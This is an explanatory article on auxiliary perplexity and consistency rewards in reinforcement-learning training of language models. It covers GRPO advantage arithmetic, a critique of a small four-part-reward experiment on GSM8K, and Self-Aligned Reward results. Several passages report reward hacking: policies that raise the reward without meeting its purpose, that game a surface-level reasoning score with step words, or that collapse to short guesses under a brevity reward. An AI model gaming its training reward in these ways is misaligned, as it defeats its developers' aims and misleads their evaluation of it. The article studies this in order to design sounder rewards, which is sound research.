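# Perplexity and consistency terms as auxiliary rewards in training language models to reason

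## What the rewards measure: correctness, perplexity and consistency

Language models learn to solve mathematics and programming problems partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempted solutions, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. The score is usually a *correctness reward*: 1 if the final answer matches a known answer or passes a check, and 0 otherwise. Some researchers add other weighted terms to this score, or use them in its place when no checker exists. Two common kinds of these *auxiliary rewards* are perplexity terms, which measure how probable a text is according to a language model, and consistency terms, which measure how well several outputs, or parts of one output, agree. Neither kind measures correctness, so they are useful only if raising them tends to raise correctness too. That depends a good deal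 on which text's probability is measured and which outputs or parts are compared.

### Probability, perplexity and entropy

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that sum to 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it and repeats. Greedy decoding instead always takes the most probable token, which Jurafsky and Martin note produces generic and often repetitive text. This suggests a risk in rewarding probability for its own sake.

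The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on everything before it. These products become tiny very quickly, so in practice people add logarithms instead, and the sum is the text's *log-probability*. A long text usually has a lower log-probability than a short one simply because the sum has more negative terms. *Perplexity* takes that effect out by averaging over the $n$ tokens:

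$$\mathrm{PPL}(y)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\Big)$$

Its lowest possible value is 1, for a text whose every token had probability 1.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) uses a question about Henry, who rides 60 miles and stops twice, once after 20 miles and once 15 miles before the end. The question asks for the distance between the stops, which is 25 miles. Suppose a model ends its solution with the four tokens "The answer is 25" and gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2 (invented numbers). The logarithms are −0.693, −0.223, −0.105 and −1.609, which add up to −2.631. Dividing by four gives −0.658, so the perplexity is exp(0.658), or about 1.93, roughly that of a coin toss at every token. If the last token were instead "40", with probability 0.7, the perplexity would drop to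 1.41 even though the answer would be wrong.

*Entropy* describes the whole distribution at one position, whichever token the model goes on to write:

$$H=-\sum_{v}p(v)\log p(v)$$

The entropy for the four-word example is 1.21. If the program divides the scores by a "temperature" of 0.1 instead of the usual 1 before applying softmax, the probability of "all" rises to 0.95 and the entropy falls to about 0.2, though the ranking of the words stays the same. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that neither entropy nor the log of perplexity is a probability of being correct unless further calibration ties it to one.

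Perplexity began as a way to grade models on text they had not written: the better predictor of unseen human text gets the lower perplexity. Even in that role it can mislead. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse a model that chooses between two options with the same confidence $c$ every time and is right a fraction $a$ of the time. Its log-perplexity on the true answers is

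$$-a\log c-(1-a)\log(1-c)$$

For example, a model with 55 percent confidence and 80 percent accuracy scores 0.638, while one with 70 percent confidence and 70 percent accuracy scores 0.611. Lower scores are better, so the less accurate model ranks higher on perplexity.

Averaging over tokens can also hide a single serious error. Veličković and colleagues also prove, for a wide class of Transformers (the standard architecture for language models), that a model which copies one sufficiently long string of bits correctly and with near-certainty must miscopy some other string whose log-perplexity is close to zero. In their experiments, the pair was a row of zeros and the same row with a 1 at the end. In a 500-token solution, one digit with probability 0.01 instead of 1 raises the perplexity by less than 1 percent, even though that digit may determine whether the calculation is correct.

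### One training step

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*, a probability distribution over responses. Most work on auxiliary rewards uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). At the start of each step, the policy generates a group of responses to each question, each consisting of a *chain of thought* (the reasoning text) and a final answer. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used 16 for each of 32 questions, or 512 per step.

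Take a group of four for Henry's question, and say that three responses end in 40 and one in 25. The correctness rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. GRPO converts each reward $r_i$ into an *advantage*, which measures it against the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to a sound step or a mistaken one. The update adjusts the model's parameters to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable. To keep the update small, clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value, and a penalty grows as the policy drifts away from a reference copy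 of the model.

This simple method works well, so auxiliary terms have to improve on it. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with only two equally weighted rewards, one for correctness and one for putting the reasoning between the right tags. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training.

Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the weight of an auxiliary reward. If every response in a group is wrong, all the correctness rewards are 0 and the group provides no training signal. Adding an auxiliary term $w\,x_i$ to those zeros makes the advantage $(w\,x_i-w\,\bar{x})/(w\,\mathrm{std}(x))$, and $w$ cancels. A weight of 0.01 therefore has the same effect as a weight of 1 in an all-wrong group, and likewise in an all-correct one. Some researchers use a variant of GRPO that subtracts the mean but doesn't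 divide by the standard deviation, so a small weight keeps the auxiliary term's effect small. Setting the weights is a separate problem, which comes up in the next experiment.

### Why add anything to correctness

On hard problems, groups often contain no successes. A policy that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will fail all sixteen attempts in a group about 85 percent of the time, and the computation used for those attempts then yields no update. For this reason, people call the correctness reward *sparse*.

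The correctness reward is also coarse. Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aligned Reward*, sorted responses to 200 mathematics questions by quality and computed the advantage that a correctness reward gives each category. Correct, concise solutions averaged 144 tokens and correct but redundant ones 236, and both got +0.5. A bare correct answer of five tokens, constructed to imitate memorisation, also got +0.5. Solutions that were partly right but ended in a wrong answer got −0.5, as did text that was completely wrong or irrelevant. The reward therefore neither discourages padding nor gives credit for partly correct reasoning. Han and colleagues want a term that distinguishes these cases. They consider a plain length penalty a poor substitute because it often suppresses necessary steps along with the padding.

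Correctness rewards also need a checker. A program can compare a number with an answer key or run code against tests, but Yang and colleagues point out that no deterministic check exists for creative writing and open-ended questions, which have many good responses. Even where a check is possible, someone has to supply the reference answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives that cost as the main motive for rewards without labels, and adds that reliable answers become harder to get as models reach or pass human experts in a field. A separately trained reward model could do the scoring instead, but DeepSeek-AI avoided this for reasoning tasks because it had found such models vulnerable to *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises the reward without achieving the reward's purpose.

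Token probabilities and agreement between answers are attractive as rewards because they are easy to obtain during training. The policy's token probabilities are already available, and GRPO already samples a group of answers per question, so counting which of them agree takes almost no extra compute. This is a good reason to try these signals, but it isn't evidence that they track the right thing.

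### Two kinds of likelihood

"Likelihood reward" can mean two different quantities, and it is a mistake to apply results about one to the other. Here $q$ is the question, $z$ is the chain of thought, $a$ is the policy's answer, and $a^*$ is the *reference answer*, the known answer in the dataset.

| Quantity | Which text it scores | Needs a known answer? |
|---|---|---|
| $\log\pi(z,a\mid q)$ | the policy's own reasoning and answer | no |
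| $\log\pi(a^*\mid q,z)$ | the reference answer, after the policy's reasoning | yes |

Suppose the reference answer is 25, but the policy has reasoned its way to 40 and is nearly certain of it. Its own text has a high probability, so a reward based on that probability is high. A reward based on the probability of the reference answer is low, because probabilities sum to 1 and 40 has most of the total. The two rewards therefore conflict on confident mistakes, which are the responses where a reward needs to be informative.

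*Confidence rewards* are based on the probabilities a model assigns to its own text. They include entropy-based versions, which favour peaked distributions regardless of which token is produced. They are appealing because they need no answer key, but long training on them can end in collapse. Rewarding the reference answer's probability ties the reward to information from outside the model. This still requires a dataset with answers, but it doesn't need a program to decide whether two differently worded answers match, so it can be used for answers longer than a number.

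### Three kinds of consistency

"Consistency" is an even looser term. It can refer to agreement across samples, where the policy answers the same question many times and a *majority-vote reward* gives 1 to every response with the most frequent answer. In the group of four above, it rewards the three responses with the answer 40. The advantages are +0.58 for each wrong response and −1.73 for the correct one, the same values as under the correctness reward but with opposite signs. If the majority had been right, the two rewards would have been identical. The usefulness of the majority-vote reward therefore depends on how often the majority is right on each question.

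Consistency can also be measured across different wordings of the same question. In Co-Reward, a method described by He and colleagues, a response earns credit for matching the majority answer to the original question, and further credit for matching the majority answer to a paraphrase. This should filter out answers that depend on how the question is phrased, but it won't filter out a misconception that survives the paraphrase, and overlooking Henry's last 15 miles could easily be one.

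*Reasoning-answer consistency* measures whether a response's final answer follows from its reasoning. *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* (Sahoo, 2025) describes a simple version that compares the last number in the reasoning with the number in the answer. This check passes a response that computes 60 − 20 = 40 and answers 40, but penalizes one whose reasoning arrives at 25 and whose answer is 40. It also penalizes a response whose reasoning arrives at 40 and whose answer is 25, which a correctness reward would accept if 25 is correct. Whether such a response should be penalized depends on what the reasoning is for.

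### Where the faith in agreement comes from

The idea that agreement signals correctness owes much to self-consistency, a method from Wang and colleagues that involves no training. They sampled 40 chains of thought per question and took the most frequent final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. They argued that a problem usually has several valid routes to its one right answer, while mistaken routes tend to lead to different answers. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5 percent with greedy decoding to 74.4 percent. Weaker models gained less. UL2, with 20 billion parameters, went from 4.1 to 7.3 percent, and its score on a letter-joining task stayed at zero. Wang and colleagues also found that the share of samples that gave the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy, and proposed using that share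 to estimate the model's uncertainty.

The same paper also compares agreement with probability. When the researchers weighted each vote by the length-normalised probability of its text, which is the inverse of perplexity, accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1 percent, no better than with a plain count. The normalised probabilities were so close together that the weights hardly mattered, and the researchers concluded that the model could not distinguish well between correct and wrong solutions. Weighting by raw probability, with no correction for length, lowered accuracy to 59.9 percent. With GPT-3, picking the single most probable sample helped much less than voting. Agreement was therefore a much better guide to correctness than perplexity in these models, though they date from 2022 and newer ones may be better calibrated.

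All of this describes a frozen model, where voting at decoding time doesn't change the samples. When the vote serves as a reward, training moves the policy toward whichever answer won, so agreement rises in the next round of samples whether or not accuracy does. The 2022 correlation between agreement and accuracy is a reason to try majority-vote rewards, but it doesn't show how long the correlation lasts under training.

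A solution made of probable tokens can still be wrong, as in Henry's question. PaLM-540B's greedy solution, which takes the most probable token at every step, is short and fluent. In it, Henry rode 60 miles and stopped after 20, so 60 − 20 = 40 miles lay between the stops. The answer follows from the reasoning, but the reasoning leaves out the 15 miles between the second stop and the end of the trip, so a correctness reward gives the solution 0. One of the sampled solutions is more laboured but reaches the correct answer. It places the first stop 20 miles in and the second 60 − 15 = 45 miles in, includes a statement that Henry made the stops in order, and then subtracts to get 25.

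## A four-part reward tested on grade-school mathematics

Sahoo added a perplexity term and a consistency term to scores for correctness and for the look of the reasoning, then compared this combined reward with a plain correctness reward on GSM8K. Accuracy was 28 percent with the combined reward and 40 percent with the plain one. Sahoo suggests that the model may have optimized for low perplexity instead of right answers, but the published numbers don't support that explanation, and the experiment is too small to establish much. It is still worth analysing, because a reward like this can favour wrong answers if its weights are badly chosen or if GRPO's arithmetic cancels them.

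### The rewards

The model had to put its reasoning and its answer in separate pairs of tags. Sahoo's binary reward is 1 for an exact match with the reference answer, plus 0.2 for using both pairs of tags. The total is capped at 1, so the tag bonus only affects wrong answers.

The other reward is a weighted sum, with weights from the configuration in the paper's appendix:

$$R=0.4\,R_{\text{correct}}+0.25\,R_{\text{perp}}+0.2\,R_{\text{reason}}+0.15\,R_{\text{consist}}$$

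The correctness component gives partial credit for being numerically close. With $a$ for the policy's answer and $a^*$ for the reference answer, it is

$$R_{\text{correct}}=0.6\,e^{-\epsilon}+\frac{0.25}{1+d}+0.15\cdot\mathbf{1}[d<1]$$

where $\epsilon=|a-a^*|/\max(|a^*|,1)$ is the relative error and $d$ is the distance between the base-10 logarithms of the two numbers. The last piece is worth 0.15 to any answer within a factor of ten. In Henry's question, where the answer is 25 miles, the wrong answer 40 has a relative error of 0.6 and scores 0.69. An answer of 24 scores 0.97. Partial credit makes some sense for a small slip in arithmetic, but 40 comes from leaving out a step, and it still gets more than two thirds of the credit.

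The perplexity component scores the policy's own text:

$$R_{\text{perp}}=0.4\,e^{-\ell_{\text{full}}/100}+0.3\,e^{-\ell_{\text{reason}}/80}+0.3\,e^{-\ell_{\text{ans}}/60}$$

The three $\ell$ values are losses for the whole response, the reasoning and the answer. Sahoo describes them as log-losses (the logarithm of perplexity), but the configuration caps perplexity at 1,000, which suggests that the code may use perplexity itself.

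The reasoning-quality score measures only surface features. Length has a weight of 0.4, with an ideal of 100 words, and step words and mathematical symbols each have a weight of 0.3. Sahoo concedes that a model can raise such a score by inserting "first" and "second" without any real logic.

The consistency component is ambiguous because the text describes comparing the last number in the reasoning with the final answer, while the printed formula compares the final answer with the reference answer. The formula gives 1 for a match and 0.5 for two numbers that differ. If the code follows the formula, this component is a second correctness reward, and the experiment didn't test consistency.

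Sahoo also tried two mixtures of the binary and four-part rewards:

$$R(t)=w(t)\,R_{\text{binary}}+\big(1-w(t)\big)\,R_{\text{four-part}}$$

In one mixture, $w$ stays at 0 until a starting step, then rises linearly to 1 and stays there. The other runs the opposite way. Each is meant as a curriculum, in which either a softer reward guides exploration before a strict one takes over, or the strict reward comes first.

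### The experiment and its noise

Sahoo trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, using LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices alongside them. Each run lasted 200 steps, with one problem and four responses per step. A whole run therefore used about 800 responses, whereas DeepSeek-R1's training used 512 responses in a single step. Every run used the same random seed, and the test set had 100 problems.

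| Reward | Test accuracy | Final perplexity | Average reward | Training accuracy, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 40% | 2.18 | 0.287 | 62.5% to 25% |
| Four-part | 28% | 2.28 | 0.589 | 62.5% to 62.5% |
| Four-part, then binary | 33% | 2.25 | 0.588 | 62.5% to 37.5% |
| Binary, then four-part | 33% | 2.19 | 0.589 | 62.5% to 37.5% |

The standard error of the difference between the first two accuracies is

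$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40\times0.60}{100}+\frac{0.28\times0.72}{100}}\approx 0.066$$

so the 12-point gap is about 1.8 standard errors, and its 95 percent interval runs from −1 to 25 points. All the models faced the same problems, so a count of the problems on which two models disagreed would make a sharper test, but the totals alone don't allow it. The interval also leaves out the variation between training runs, which a single seed can't reveal.

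The appendix has statistics that look much stronger, including t = −28.6 for the binary reward against the four-part reward. That test apparently compares average rewards, 0.287 for binary and 0.589 for four-part, which differ because the two formulas have different scales. It doesn't measure accuracy, which was higher in the binary run despite the negative t.

The training accuracies rank the runs differently from the test scores. The binary reward has the best test score but the largest fall in training accuracy, while the four-part reward has the worst test score but no fall. Every training figure is a multiple of one eighth, so each probably comes from only eight responses, and the differences between them are probably noise.

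The text and the configuration also differ on what Sahoo ran. The text gives four responses per problem, a switch between rewards over steps 50 to 150, and greedy decoding at test time. The configuration has two responses, a switch over steps 3 to 7, and sampling at a temperature of 0.7. If the switch happened over steps 3 to 7, each mixture spent nearly the whole run on a single reward. The mixture that ended on the binary reward would then almost repeat the binary run, yet it scored 33 percent instead of 40. The other would almost repeat the four-part run, yet it scored 33 instead of 28. Differences of five to seven points between near-repeats would make the 12-point gap between the binary and four-part runs much less convincing.

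Neither schedule explains the average rewards. A run that spent at least half its steps on the binary reward should average well below 0.589, but both mixtures averaged almost the same as the four-part run. Perhaps the log recorded the four-part score even when the policy was training on the binary reward, or the switch to the binary reward never happened.

All four accuracies are low for this model, which Han and colleagues measured at 76 percent on GSM8K before any training. A likely reason is that the configuration cuts test responses off at 200 tokens, while the untrained model's solutions averaged 315 tokens in Han and colleagues' evaluation. A solution cut off before its answer counts as wrong, so part of the gap between Sahoo's rewards may come from how many solutions finished in time. Testing the trained models again with a higher limit would check this and take little compute.

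Sahoo reports that the four-part reward made training more stable than the binary reward did, scoring 0.911 against 0.862 on a measure defined as 1/(1 + variance of the reward). But the correctness formula gives even a badly wrong answer 0.69, which keeps the rewards in a narrow range and lowers their variance regardless of what the model learns.

### Did the model optimise perplexity instead?

The four-part run ended with the highest perplexity of all the runs, 2.28, and the binary run with the lowest, 2.18. This is evidence against the claim that the policy sacrificed accuracy to produce more predictable text, since that should have lowered its perplexity. The differences are small and come from single runs, so they don't show that rewarding low perplexity raised it.

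Sahoo's evidence for the claim is a plot of the reward components, from which the paper concludes that the model quickly maximised the easy ones, such as perplexity. But the decay constants suggest that the perplexity component would look maximised from the first step, without any learning. At a perplexity of 2.28, it is already about 0.97 out of a possible 1 if the code uses perplexity, and about 0.99 if it uses log-loss.

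For the same reason, lowering perplexity adds little reward. Halving it from 4 to 2 raises the total reward by about 0.006 on the first reading and 0.002 on the second, while adding three step words could raise it by up to 0.06. The perplexity term can still determine an update when the other components are nearly tied, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of a 12-point loss.

Unlike the binary reward, the four-part reward also gives credit for wrong numbers, favours a particular length, and rewards step words and symbols, any of which could lower accuracy. The experiment changed all of these at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them. A test of perplexity would keep the binary correctness reward, add only the perplexity term, and repeat the run with several weights and seeds.

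### When a fluent wrong answer outranks a correct one

Take a reward with a correctness score $c$ and one auxiliary score $x$, weighted $w_c$ and $w_x$. A correct response has $c=1$. A wrong response outranks it when

$$w_x\,(x_{\text{wrong}}-x_{\text{correct}})>w_c\,(1-c_{\text{wrong}})$$

With a binary correctness reward, $c_{\text{wrong}}$ is 0. Suppose $x$ is a fluency score between 0 and 1, the correct response scores 0.40, the wrong one scores 0.65, and $w_c$ is 1. The wrong response then gets the higher total reward only if the auxiliary weight $w_x$ exceeds 4. No wrong response can outscore a correct one as long as $x$ stays between 0 and 1 and $w_x$ is smaller than $w_c$. With several such terms, the sum of their weights must be smaller than $w_c$ to guarantee this.

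Sahoo's weights fail this test, since the three auxiliary weights add up to 0.6 and correctness has 0.4. Partial credit reduces the effect of correctness further. In Henry's question, answering 25 instead of 40 adds only 0.4 × (1 − 0.69), or about 0.125, to the reward. If both solutions are equally predictable and each answer follows from its reasoning, the wrong one earns more whenever its reasoning-quality score is at least 0.63 higher. A padded wrong solution with many step words could score that much higher than a terse correct one. Under the printed consistency formula, the correct answer's lead grows to 0.2, the most that the reasoning-quality term can add.

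Raw log-probability is riskier still because it has no lower limit. At an average of −0.5 per token, a 100-token response has a log-probability of −50 and a 200-token response has −100. With any weight above 0.02, the shorter response would score higher even if it were wrong and the longer one correct. A designer can prevent this by averaging over tokens and clipping the result to a fixed range.

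### How GRPO cancels a small weight

The auxiliary term can still have a large influence even when its weight is small enough that every correct response scores higher than every wrong one. When every response in a group is wrong, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the weight. For example, four wrong responses with fluency scores of 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.65 have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.094. The table compares their advantages under GRPO and under mean-centring, which omits the division.

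| Fluency score | Advantage with division, any weight | Mean-centring only, weight 0.1 | Mean-centring only, weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −1.07 | −0.010 | −0.0010 |
| 0.45 | −0.53 | −0.005 | −0.0005 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.65 | +1.60 | +0.015 | +0.0015 |

In practice, programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, work out its effect. For a weight $w$, a standard deviation $s$ and a constant $\delta$, the advantage is

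$$A_i=\frac{w\,(x_i-\bar{x})}{w\,s+\delta}=\frac{x_i-\bar{x}}{s+\delta/w}$$

They use a constant of one millionth. In the example above, even a weight of 0.00001 would leave the advantages at about half their full size.

Fluency matters much less when one response in the group is correct. Suppose the weight is 0.1 and the response with a fluency of 0.50 is correct. Its advantage is +1.73, and the three wrong responses get −0.60, −0.59 and −0.54. Differences in fluency now separate the wrong responses by at most 0.06, compared with 2.67 in the all-wrong group. The most fluent response in the all-wrong group has an advantage of +1.60, so it is reinforced almost as strongly as a lone correct answer.

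Groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong are common. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate that they would make up 44 percent of groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates. These groups would otherwise produce no update, but an auxiliary reward can make them produce full-sized updates that contain no information about correctness.

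Sahoo's configuration uses groups of two, which are an extreme case. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the higher-scoring response +1 and the other −1, whether their rewards differ by 0.5 or by 0.005, so the weights only affect which response scores higher.

### Evidence from larger experiments

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained a different version of Qwen3-4B with a correctness reward and a brevity reward, which was 1 for any response under 200 tokens. They weighted correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, so a short wrong answer could never outrank a correct one. Training still collapsed, with responses shrinking to nine tokens, little more than a guess. The model solved 21 percent of problems at least once in four attempts, compared with 63 percent after training on correctness alone. Li and colleagues attribute the failure of small weights to hard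 problems, which produce groups of responses that are all wrong.

Smaller weights sometimes delayed the collapse, and one setting avoided it. With a deliberately flawed reward for negative answers, the 0.9 and 0.1 weighting worked on the 4-billion-parameter model but failed on a 1.7-billion-parameter one. Success with a weighting on one model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

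The division can also cause trouble when every answer is correct. In *CONCUR*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mixture of mathematics, programming, instruction-following and writing. Their mathematics reward included a length score that was zero for wrong answers. Even so, dropping the auxiliary rewards raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on six mathematics benchmarks by 7.9 points. When all the responses to a problem are correct, their rewards differ only in the length score, so the update depends only on length. But dropping the auxiliary rewards also lowered the writing score by 5.3 points, so they helped where correctness wasn't the only aim.

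### Ways to keep the weight small

Mean-centring comes from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which proposed it for a different reason. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra influence to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Removing the division matters more for perplexity-like scores than for binary ones. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains that the division magnifies small, noisy differences to values of around one. In its experiments, removing the division improved results with a continuous, noisy reward but made little difference with a sparse, noise-free one.

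Mean-centring doesn't fix a badly weighted reward. Li and colleagues also tried it with equal weights for correctness and brevity, and the 4-billion-parameter model again ended up giving nine-token responses. At equal weights, a short wrong answer gets the same reward as a long correct one and is much easier to produce. When Leng and colleagues removed the division from GRPO, mathematics scores were still more than six points below those of the run without auxiliary rewards.

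*GDPO* (2026) instead standardises each reward separately before adding them up. The weights apply after the division, so they don't cancel within a group, but standardising discards the original size of the differences. Leng and colleagues give the example of eight correct responses, one of which has a lower length score. With equal weights, that response gets −2.47 whether the shortfall is 0.01 or 0.5. A wrong answer in a group where half the answers are correct gets −1.87, a smaller penalty.

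Giving the auxiliary reward only to correct answers removes the problem in all-wrong groups. Li and colleagues gave 0 to every wrong answer, 0.5 to a long correct one and 1 to a short correct one. This prevented the collapse. At least one of four attempts was correct on 58 percent of problems, and responses were 44 percent shorter than with a reward for correctness alone. However, the scheme still reduced accuracy by five percentage points, and it gives no credit for partly correct reasoning, though giving such credit is one reason to add an auxiliary term.

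Han and colleagues keep that credit by combining a small weight with mean-centring. They clip their perplexity-based term to between −1 and 1 and weight it by 0.2, so a correct response gets at least 0.8 and a wrong one at most 0.2. In a group where every response is wrong, the term still determines which responses training favours, but their advantages can differ by no more than 0.4.

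## Adding the perplexity drop that the question causes

Han and colleagues' perplexity term, Self-Aligned Reward, measures how much easier a response is for the model to predict with the question than without it. Their experiment is the clearest test of adding a perplexity term to a correctness reward, because an ablation isolates the term and the training runs were far larger than Sahoo's. Each GRPO run had 500 steps, with 1,024 responses per step to problems from a set of about 23,000 in mathematics. The term shortened responses in all eight main comparisons, but its effect on accuracy was usually small and sometimes negative, and using it as the only reward ruined the model.

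### The formula

With $q$ for the question and $y$ for the whole response, the reward is

$$R=R_{\text{correct}}+0.2\,R_{\text{drop}},\qquad R_{\text{drop}}=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y)-\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid q)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y)},\,-1,\,1\Big)$$

The policy computes both perplexities. For $\mathrm{PPL}(y)$, the program blanks out the question but keeps the general instructions. If the question lowers a response's perplexity from 3 to 2, the score is 0.33. The score is 0 if the question makes no difference and negative if it makes the response harder to predict.

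A plain perplexity reward would use only $\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid q)$, so stock phrases would raise the reward. "Let's solve this step by step" is very predictable, but it is about as predictable without the question, so it adds almost nothing to the perplexity drop that the question causes.

Computing the perplexity drop takes one more pass through the model per response. The first 200 steps for Qwen3-4B still took fewer GPU hours than plain GRPO (46.6 against 48.1), because the responses were shorter and so quicker to generate.

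### Which tokens raise the score

Ignoring the clipping, the score depends on an average over the $n$ tokens of the response:

$$R_{\text{drop}}=1-\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}v_t\Big),\qquad v_t=\log\frac{p(y_t\mid q,\,y_{<t})}{p(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

A token has a high $v_t$ if it is likely given the question and unlikely without it. Han and colleagues illustrate this with a GSM8K problem. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18 a day. In a correct solution, the first mentions of "Janet", "duck" and "16" score highly because only the question could have supplied them. The second "Janet" scores low because the name is already predictable from the response.

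The probabilities below are invented, but they show the same pattern for the step 16 − 3 = 13.

| Token | Probability with the question | Probability without it | $v_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "16", first mention | 0.90 | 0.01 | 4.50 |
| "16", second mention | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| "13", after "16 − 3 =" | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| "12" in the same place, a mistake | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |

The last two rows show a weakness of the perplexity drop. The correct result and the mistake get nearly the same score because the question hardly changes the probability of either. A plain perplexity reward would at least reflect that "12" is improbable. The drop mostly cancels this out, so it measures how closely a response depends on the question much more than whether the arithmetic is right.

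The score favors short text because it averages $v_t$ over the tokens. If the values of $v_t$ in a 100-token solution add up to 40, the score is $1-e^{-0.4}$, or 0.33. Another 100 tokens with values near zero would lower it to 0.18. Padding has this effect, but so do necessary calculations, since "13 − 4 = 9" is also predictable from the text before it. The formula doesn't distinguish calculations from padding, so only the correctness reward discourages the model from leaving the calculations out.

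### Scores for six kinds of answer

Han and colleagues used 200 questions to show how coarse a correctness reward is. They also computed advantages for these questions with the perplexity drop included, using a weight of 1 instead of the training weight of 0.2. The correctness reward contributes +0.5 or −0.5 to each advantage. Subtracting it leaves the drop's contribution, and multiplying that by 0.2 gives the drop's contribution at the training weight.

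| Kind of answer | Tokens | Advantage at weight 1 | Part due to the drop | Advantage at weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and concise | 144 | 1.15 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Correct but redundant | 236 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Partly correct, wrong answer | 457 | −0.01 | 0.49 | −0.40 |
| Completely wrong or irrelevant | 406 | −1.44 | −0.94 | −0.69 |
| Correct, no reasoning | 5 | −0.04 | −0.54 | 0.39 |
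| Incorrect, no reasoning | 5 | −0.68 | −0.18 | −0.54 |

As Han and colleagues wanted, the perplexity drop favours concise solutions over redundant ones and penalises irrelevant text much more than a partly correct attempt. But it is almost the same for a partly correct attempt as for a redundant correct solution. In a version of the duck-egg problem in the paper's first version, one response works out 16 − 3 − 4 as 2 and answers $4, while another reaches the correct answer, $18, by a roundabout route. Their advantages are −0.16 and 0.84 respectively. The difference of exactly 1 is the correctness reward, so the perplexity drop did not penalise the error.

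Han and colleagues also conclude that the term discourages memorised answers, since a correct answer with no reasoning gets −0.04. This holds at a weight of 1, where such an answer ranks slightly below a partly correct attempt with the wrong answer. At the training weight, its advantage is 0.39, so training would still reinforce it, though less than a worked solution. The perplexity drop also ranks correct answers without reasoning below incorrect ones without reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with using it to measure quality.

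### Results on four models

Han and colleagues trained Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, Google's Gemma3-1B and two Qwen3 models. They used both GRPO and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of comparing responses within a group. Their GRPO runs used mean-centring because responses had become unexpectedly short with the standard version. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with average response length in tokens in brackets.

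| Model | Untrained | PPO | PPO + drop | GRPO | GRPO + drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.5% (825) | 49.0% (930) | 52.5% (624) | 53.4% (763) | 54.1% (602) |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.0% (765) | 67.3% (1,333) | 66.3% (759) | 69.1% (1,031) | 71.4% (894) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 35.2% (850) | 40.2% (799) | 45.4% (394) | 45.9% (448) | 46.2% (368) |
| Gemma3-1B | 22.6% (1,097) | 29.7% (1,573) | 29.1% (1,170) | 31.8% (1,866) | 32.2% (1,017) |

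The paper's abstract claims that responses are 30 percent shorter and accuracy is 4 percent higher. The length figure is about right as an average over the eight comparisons. The accuracy figure matches the average relative gain with PPO, but that average combines large gains on two models with losses on Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-1B. With GRPO, the average relative gain is under 2 percent, and the term added less than one percentage point on three of the four models. The tables give no error bars, so gains of that size could easily come from differences between training runs.

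GRPO's largest gain was on Qwen3-4B and came mostly from the hardest problems. Accuracy rose from 30.1 to 35.7 percent on a set of 933 AIME problems and from 53.8 to 57.7 percent on NuminaMath, a collection of competition problems. On MATH, another competition benchmark, accuracy barely changed. With PPO, the same model lost the most accuracy on MATH, where it fell from 82.2 to 78.7 percent and responses shortened from 1,132 tokens to 652.

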